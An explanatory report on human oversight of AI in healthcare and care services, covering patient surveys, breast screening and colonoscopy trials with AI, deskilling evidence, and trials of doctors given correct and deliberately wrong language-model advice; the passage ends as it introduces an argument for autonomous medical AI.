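# Human oversight of AI decisions in healthcare, eldercare and wellness services

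## What human oversight means in care and why it is demanded

Human oversight of AI in care means arrangements that let a person understand, check, change or stop what an AI system decides or recommends about someone who relies on a service. The system may read a scan, draft a message to a patient, predict how long an older person will need a nursing home bed, or add a charge to a hotel bill. The reviewer, who checks the output, may be a doctor, a care assessor, a care worker or a hotel employee. The developer makes the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital, insurer, care agency or hotel, puts it to use.

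In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by AARP, the US organisation for people over 50, 81% of physicians used AI at work, most often to summarise research, write discharge instructions and document visits. Its use in clinical decisions can be much rarer. In a 2025 survey of British general practitioners, cited in King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), 28% used AI for some part of their work and 8% for clinical decisions. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

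### The terms

A human is in the loop when an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. In radiology, a radiologist usually reads and edits an AI-generated report before it enters the patient's record, as *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes. Retrospective review means checking all or a sample of AI decisions after they have taken effect. For example, a senior radiologist might recheck last month's AI-assisted head scans for missed bleeds. This is too late to help those patients, but it can reveal a slow decline in the system's accuracy that nobody would notice in a single scan. In an intermediate arrangement, a human "on the loop" monitors the system continuously without intervening in each decision. Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026), in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, mention ChestLink, a product that can report normal chest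 X-rays autonomously.

An override is the reviewer's power to replace the AI's result with their own decision. Toro-Tobon gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. She can decline the biopsy, but she must then document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she faces liability for the delay if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the flag is easier for her, but the patient then undergoes a needless biopsy. A reviewer without this power can only escalate, or pass the case to someone who has it, as when a care worker who doubts a fall alert rings the nurse.

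Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. A pathologist with a queue of slides might accept an AI count of abnormal cells that she would have disputed had she counted them herself. Deskilling is the loss of a professional's ability through reliance on an automated aid. A radiologist who always reads with AI may slowly get worse at reading without it. Gitau (2026) connects the two in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*. Hospitals want AI for bone marrow slides because specialists are scarce, but specialists maintain their skill by reading routine slides. If AI takes over that work, reviewers may become less and less able to notice when the system is wrong. Gitau argues for this effect but does not measure it.

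*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention by people to reduce the risks of an AI system. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A signature on a form is therefore not effective oversight unless it sometimes changes what happens to the patient.

### What the reviewer is there to do

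Gaube and colleagues note that people who call for oversight often don't say what it should consist of. Reviewers in care are given three jobs, and the same person can do one well and another badly.

Most people probably think of human oversight as catching errors. For example, an AI tool misses a bleed on a head scan, and the radiologist sees it and corrects the report. This kind of oversight works only if there is a right answer that the reviewer can find, and there are fewer errors to catch as the AI improves.

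Clinicians need to apply judgement and values even when the output contains no error. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, an analysis of multidisciplinary focus groups, raises the possibility of decisions that are mathematically valid but ethically unacceptable. A treatment plan can fit the recorded symptoms and still be wrong for a patient who would abandon it within a week. Establishing the facts can also require judgement. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, normally requires that at least 10% of the marrow's cells be clonal plasma cells, and Gitau points out that experienced haematologists classify borderline cells differently. If a model gives a cell 52% odds of being a plasma cell and the software displays only "plasma cell", clinicians can't take that uncertainty into account when deciding on chemotherapy.

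A person does not need to be more accurate than the AI to be answerable to the patient. According to *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, patients should be able to identify who answers for a decision, ask for a human to reconsider it, learn the reasons and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. Someone would still need to fill this role even if the AI never made a mistake. The role can also fail in its own way, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

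### Why care needs all three

In care, checking a decision before it takes effect is much more useful than checking it a month later, because an error such as a missed brain haemorrhage does damage that no later correction can undo. By contrast, a hotel guest overcharged by an algorithm can usually get the money back.

People receiving care are often poorly placed to spot mistakes. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that patients should be able to know about AI in their care, choose or contest it, and reach a human who can intervene. But unconscious patients, children, and people with delirium or cognitive impairment may be unable to do any of this alone. Someone else has to notice mistakes for them, and for a frail person without close family, that may well be the person reviewing the AI's decisions.

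A human can also notice facts that nobody has entered into a computer. A home visitor can see that the pill boxes are unopened, or learn that the daughter who did the cooking has moved away. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II describes how governance relies on this kind of knowledge by leaving much of the work to the provider in the room, who "presumably knows the patient" and the local health system. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that Price thinks regulators rely on this knowledge too heavily.

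Consent also requires someone to make judgments at the bedside. Yu wants patients to learn which decisions AI can influence and which remain with humans, since they learn little from a bare notice that a hospital "uses AI". A right to refuse is also of little use where the hospital offers no reasonable alternative, and in an emergency a long explanation could itself do harm.

Finally, patients follow advice partly because they believe the person giving it is on their side. In a nationally representative US survey for AARP, 69% of people aged 50 and over were not comfortable sharing personal health information with an AI health tool, most often because they trusted the doctor in the room more. Patients expect their doctor to put them first even if the deployer has a budget to protect.

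### What patients and older people want

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that patients will accept AI as long as a person makes the final decision. The largest, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate, 72.9% wanted the two to work together with physicians deciding, 6.6% wanted physicians alone and 4.4% wanted AI alone. In 2023, staff handed the questionnaires to whoever was in the waiting room, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between the first answer and the other two is very wide.

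The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) comes closer to testing how much people value a human check. In 2025 the foundation asked 8,000 members of the UK public about six uses of AI in the National Health Service. It told half of them that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that nobody would. Support was markedly lower in the second group, with the largest gap for diagnosis and treatment. In a separate question, 70% said a human check on AI outputs mattered more than getting test results as fast as possible. Opinion was much more evenly split on human contact itself, with 55% saying it was more important to always get health advice from a person and 45% saying it was more important to get it as quickly as possible.

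Older Americans are also more comfortable with AI doing paperwork than making decisions. In AARP's 2026 survey of adults aged 50 and over, 54% were comfortable with AI for billing documentation, 38% with AI that assists in diagnosis or treatment, and 30% with AI that decides on prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. Nine in ten said patients should have a right to know when AI is used in their care, yet only 9% said a provider had ever explained its use to them. The University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 in February 2025. Its report, *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*, found that 92% wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI, and 46% had very little or no trust in AI-generated information. Among US adults of all ages, Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 63% wanted more say over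 AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

People also seem to care whether the physician or the AI goes first. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 US adults which arrangement they trusted most in a complex case. Of these, 62.8% chose a physician working alone, 26.7% chose a physician who diagnoses first and then consults AI, and 7.8% chose AI first with a physician checking. Much human-in-the-loop review works this last way, so the safeguard deployers offer may not be the one patients picture. Over 80% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that future physicians would rely too heavily on AI.

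Trust in the human is also conditional. King's College London surveyed 2,093 UK adults in March 2026, and 58% trusted a doctor over AI to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. When respondents were asked about a doctor at the end of a long, busy shift, the figure fell to 45%. If an approved AI tool contradicted a doctor's diagnosis, 55% would want a second doctor to review the case, and 7% would follow the AI.

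However, *Nearly Half of Consumers Trust AI as Much as or More Than...* (2026), from the US Employee Benefit Research Institute, reports that nearly half of privately insured adults surveyed in 2025 trusted AI health tools at least as much as their provider. The sample excluded people with only public insurance, which covers most older Americans. In January 2026, an SSRS poll of US adults for Ohio State University's medical centre found that only 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024, so familiarity doesn't seem to be making people less cautious.

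### Conditions for a check that works

Wanting a human check is one thing and having a working one is another. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen (2026) name four conditions in a commentary that Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises:

- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
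- practical ability to intervene

Any one of these conditions can be missing even when the others are met. A nurse may know that an alarm misfires after surgery and have the right to ignore it, but have no time to examine the patient. A doctor may spot a wrong dose after the pharmacy has already sent the drug out. The endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule has authority on paper, but it is hard to use. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want deployers to build these conditions into every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, rather than rely on individual vigilance.

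Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues are more pessimistic. In a Lancet viewpoint of June 2026, excerpted in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), they argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. Time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval. They consider a model that needs a human continuously available unrealistic, and possibly riskier than none, in many poorer countries, where clinicians carry extraordinarily large patient loads.

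Both papers would give reviewers more room to question the AI, but they disagree about whether a well-equipped reviewer would be enough. The viewpoint rightly raises a problem that the four conditions don't solve on their own. AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time can't tell that a tool systematically underrates the risk in one group, however much time she has, because such patterns show up only in pooled records. Retrospective review can find some of them, for example by monitoring fairness between groups, as Gaube and colleagues suggest. Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further by treating AI as one input to clinical deliberation, giving communities authority to suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Their argument rests on theory and other people's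 studies, so it can't establish how often oversight is symbolic in any particular hospital.

### The arithmetic of review

Even a conscientious reviewer can make results worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the reviewer wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs. The errors that remain are those the reviewer misses plus those the reviewer adds:

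final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The numbers below are illustrative and come from no study.

| Per 1,000 cases | *e* = 10%, *c* = 60%, *f* = 3% | *e* = 2%, *c* = 40%, *f* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 60 | 8 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 27 | about 29 |
| Errors after review | 67 (6.7%) | about 41 (4.1%) |
| Cases where reviewer and AI agree | 91.3% | 96.3% |

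With the weaker AI, review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.7%. With the stronger AI, a reviewer who also changes 3% of correct outputs roughly doubles the error rate, from 2% to 4.1%. Review reduces errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. In the right-hand column, even a reviewer who caught all 20 errors would leave more errors than there were before, because they would add 29.

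The lower catch rate in that column is a guess, but it is consistent with guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which notes that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs. A better AI therefore leaves fewer errors and may also make the reviewer worse at finding them. Real cases on the wrong side of the break-even line may already exist. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems alone can outperform humans who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. Those tasks isolate reasoning from the rest of clinical practice, and many of the participants had never used advanced generative AI, so the result may not apply on a ward.

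The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer and the AI reach the same decision, does not show whether review helps here, because it is higher in the column where review does harm.

A second opinion could reduce errors considerably. In the right-hand column, the reviewer and the AI disagree in only about 37 cases per 1,000. If every disagreement went to a second doctor, as most people in the King's College London survey wanted, and that doctor always decided correctly, only the 12 errors that the reviewer missed would remain, an error rate of 1.2%. No real doctor is always right, but 37 extra consultations per 1,000 cases is little extra work for a large part of that gain.

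The formula also counts every error as equally bad. If the eight errors the reviewer corrects are missed cancers and the 29 new ones are unnecessary follow-up scans, a hospital might reasonably keep the reviewer. With these numbers, keeping the reviewer is justified only if a corrected error is at least 3.7 times as harmful as an added one.

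## Breast cancer screening where AI sorts the scans and radiologists read them

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray, because a second reader catches cancers the first misses. Difficult or disputed cases go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. The two readers work independently in Germany, but in Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second can see what the first concluded.

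Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time for what it adds, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis that put the gain at 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading also misses many cancers. Germany's programme detected only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Since the great majority of women screened have no cancer, radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal scans.

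### How the Swedish trial worked

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. Each examination in the AI group went through four steps:

1. Software called Transpara gave the examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The worklist flagged roughly the riskiest 1% as extra high risk.
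3. The radiologist, who could see the score from the start, read the images without any marks. If the score was 8 or more, she then switched on marks around the suspicious areas.
4. She cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. Her instructions were to recall extra-high-risk cases unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

So a radiologist still read every woman's scans, but more than nine in ten women had one reader instead of two. The researchers deliberately showed the scores early to influence the radiologists' judgement. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and that a high one would make them look harder.

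Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this procedure or to standard double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

### What the trial found

The first four rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three come from the two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

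| Measure | Meaning | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recall rate | Share of women whom radiologists called back | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Screen readings | Number of times a radiologist read an examination | 61,248 | 109,692 |
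| Interval cancer rate | Cancers that screening did not find and that came to light before the next screen or within two years, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | Cancers found at screening, as a share of those plus the interval cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and the AI group required 44.2% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that, for the first 80,000 women, this saved 4.6 months of work for one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour.

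The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers aimed to show that the AI procedure would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just within the limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that halving the human reading of most scans did no serious harm, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

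The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how many women benefited, because sensitivity counts every cancer found as a success. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screens (82 against 93, calculated from the published rates). Most of the remaining 65 would presumably have been found at a later screen. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the AI group had no excess of the low-grade in situ cancers that are most likely to be harmless.

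### What the radiologists added

The radiologists' contribution is clearest among the scans that the software rated highest risk. In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have brought back another 301 women. Some of them may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed and that would emerge only later. Still, the radiologists' willingness to overrule the software contributed greatly to the trial's unchanged specificity.

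Radiologists contributed much less to examinations with low scores. They read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or about one per 5,000 readings. However, symptoms that women reported, such as a lump, led to 114 of the 440 recalls among those with scores of 1 to 9. A programme that left these scans to software would still need someone to act on reported symptoms.

Radiologists read the scans in both groups, so the trial can't show whether radiologists and software together do better than the software alone. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the information they saw. A group with one unaided radiologist per scan would have helped separate the harm of removing a reader from the benefit of the marks and scores.

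Lång and colleagues infer from the steady false positive rate that the scores did not cause harmful automation bias. But that rate can only reveal bias that leads radiologists to recall healthy women because the software flagged them. If a radiologist dismissed a cancer because its score was low, the mistake would show up as an interval cancer. Interval cancers did not rise overall in the follow-up, which is somewhat reassuring, but better detection among high-scoring scans could have offset worse reading among low-scoring ones. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once people come to regard the system as safe.

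### Germany's safety net

In PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme, the AI's most important intervention came after the radiologist's first judgement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every woman's scans. The 119 radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to use viewing software from the company Vara. Vara employees were among the paper's authors.

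The software tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone opened them. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% without showing the radiologist which they were. If she called one of these normal, a "safety net" alert outlined the suspicious area, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion. Because she judged these scans before seeing any alert, the software couldn't steer her initial reading of them.

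Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one in 11 of the alerts shown therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, which may be slightly too strong because the other reader could have sent some of the same scans to the consensus meeting. Still, these diagnoses are the most direct evidence in either study of AI correcting a human. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right, and finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

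Radiologists in the AI group also corrected the software, finding 20 cancers among the scans it had tagged as normal, but they had to recall 1,905 women to do so. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole. They spent a median of 16 seconds reading each of these scans, compared with 30 seconds for untagged scans and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. This is a sensible use of time if the tag is right, but it also means that radiologists spent the least time on the scans where a software error would be hardest to notice.

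Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the gap widens only after weighting for who read the scan and whether the software had tagged it as normal. The weighting was needed because some radiologists read the "normal" scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This put more of the cancers into the comparison group. The researchers tested the weighting in several ways and it held up, but MASAI's random assignment avoids the problem. PRAIM has no AI-only group either, so its 204 and 20 cancers show that radiologists and the software each caught some of the other's mistakes, but not how the software would have performed deciding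 alone.

### Proposals to leave some scans to AI

Because so few of the low-risk scans contain cancer, one proposal is for radiologists to stop reading them. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Reading work fell by 56.7%, and recalls were 15% lower than in the comparison group. Detection was 16.7% higher, only slightly below the 17.6% increase when radiologists read every scan. A similar calculation for MASAI's first 80,000 women suggests that not reading scans scored 1 to 7 would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings in the AI group and missed six of the 244 cancers found.

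Both calculations assume that radiologists would read the other scans as they did before. They might read them differently once software had singled out every scan they saw. The calculations also leave out any further cancers that radiologists missed in the low-risk scans.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, comes closest to a real test. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and that AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. "Alone" here means that AI replaced the initial readers, but suspicious scans still went to a consensus meeting where radiologists could see the AI's findings. Software did not recall a woman on its own in any of these three studies.

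Better software would strengthen the case for AI-only reading, though perhaps less than the headline figures suggest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share stayed at about 45%, and some of these cancers may not be visible on the earlier mammogram. The upgrade thus improved the software only on cancers that radiologists already catch.

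Removing radiologists also raises the question of who is responsible for a missed cancer. Lång and colleagues point out that leaving the recall decision with radiologists fits existing medical and legal requirements, but how those requirements apply to software that reads scans alone is uncertain. A programme could therefore have good statistical grounds for dropping the human reader well before it has settled that question.

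### Whether reviewers keep their skill

These human checks are less useful if radiologists lose skill by relying on AI, which is known as deskilling. The best-known evidence that this might happen comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

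*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting these growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience.

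The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways, and busier doctors may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. She also doubts that the results carry over to the United States, where the target detection rate is 35%. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, as would be expected if part of the drop was a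 return to normal after an unusually good period.

Another figure from the study suggests that deskilling is an incomplete explanation. In the second period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, no better than the same doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. If lost vigilance were the only cause, using AI should have made up for most of it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. But the same pattern would appear if there were fewer adenomas to find in the second period.

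Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Neither before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

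The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also had many months to improve naturally, which could hide a loss. And the study was small enough to miss a real effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

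*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But a letter on the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI, and suggests that the software draws attention towards trivial growths. Patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed despite the statistical matching, so this too is a hypothesis. If it is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor guide to whether doctors are keeping the skills that matter most.

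The evidence so far makes deskilling plausible but doesn't establish it. In correspondence about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as generating hypotheses and call for trials to test them. In a letter published alongside that reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention elsewhere. They think this becomes dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Both seem worth doing even if the drop in the Polish study is mostly an artefact, since a hospital can't know whether its doctors' skills have declined unless it measures their unaided performance.

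For mammography, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. This is a concern for any AI safety net, because radiologists who know that an alert will follow may look less carefully the first time. The MASAI trial provides indirect evidence on the longer-term risk. Its radiologists alternated between AI-supported and ordinary reading for 20 months, much as the Polish doctors did for three months. Their detection rate without AI over the whole trial was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison is rough, and two people read each of those scans, so one could have caught cancers the other missed.

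## Trials of doctors given right and wrong AI advice

Researchers in the screening studies did not control when the software was wrong, so they had to infer from later cancers how well radiologists had checked it. Trials with written cases test this more directly, because researchers can insert the errors themselves. Most of these trials use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It reads a description of a patient and writes out likely diagnoses with reasons, which the doctor then evaluates.

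### Planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial of automation bias among physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

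Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and everyone could also consult ordinary medical resources. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

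| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the second group still received correct advice in three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group's reasoning score was about 28 points lower per case on the other three.

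However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice. Only the harm is automation bias. Some of the loss probably is harm, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

The same figures also suggest that trained doctors are a useful check on AI advice, though they miss many errors. If the planted errors made ChatGPT's top diagnosis wrong in all three cases, a physician who always followed it would have scored about 50%, but these physicians averaged 76%. That average implies that they reached the right diagnosis in roughly 54% to 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of them must have done so without opening the advice, so this range doesn't measure only how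 often physicians caught the errors.

Experience seems to help doctors resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

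In both experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The results are therefore hard to apply to a more accurate tool, whose rarer errors might be easier to miss.

### Doctors working with AI and AI working alone

Doctors can also fail to benefit from AI that is usually right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians who used it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more structured way of working would help. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up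 to six cases in an hour.

The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two workflows:

- **AI first:** The doctor pasted in the case, read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote her own answer.
- **AI second:** The doctor wrote an answer using conventional resources such as medical websites. She then pasted it in with the case, read the AI's response, and revised or kept her answer.

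In both workflows, the system could display a table of where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed. The conventional baseline was the AI-second group's first answers, which those doctors wrote before they saw any AI output.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI second | 82% |
| Doctors with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

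(The paper's abstract gives 90% for AI alone, which seems to be the median.)

Both workflows clearly beat conventional resources. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two workflows on the overall score, or between either workflow and AI alone. It was designed to detect a difference of about 10 points between the workflows, so it could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The result is consistent with doctors either slightly worsening the AI's answers or making no difference.

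Doctors in the AI-second group wrote their answers before seeing the AI's response, so the researchers could measure how it changed them. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). In 11 of those 12, the score fell by one point out of four. The ratio of improvements to declines is good, but Everett and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how often such declines would harm a real patient.

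### What the pooled studies measure

Researchers have mostly tested whether doctors do better with AI, and much less often whether adding a doctor improves on the AI alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to October 2025 in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 88 of them on diagnosis. About 86% reported a favourable result. They warn against treating this figure as an estimate of how well human-AI teams work, since a favourable result could mean better accuracy, faster work or just that staff liked the tool. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, four measured patients' clinical outcomes.

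Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that clinician–AI teams seldom outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone in the studies that tested both. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

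*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. A session of about an hour shows how doctors treat an AI that is new to them. After six months of using it on a ward, they might check it better because they have learned where it fails, or they might have stopped checking.

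### The argument that a human checker will worsen care

In August 2026 the journal JAMA published an article arguing that human review of AI will eventually harm patients. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

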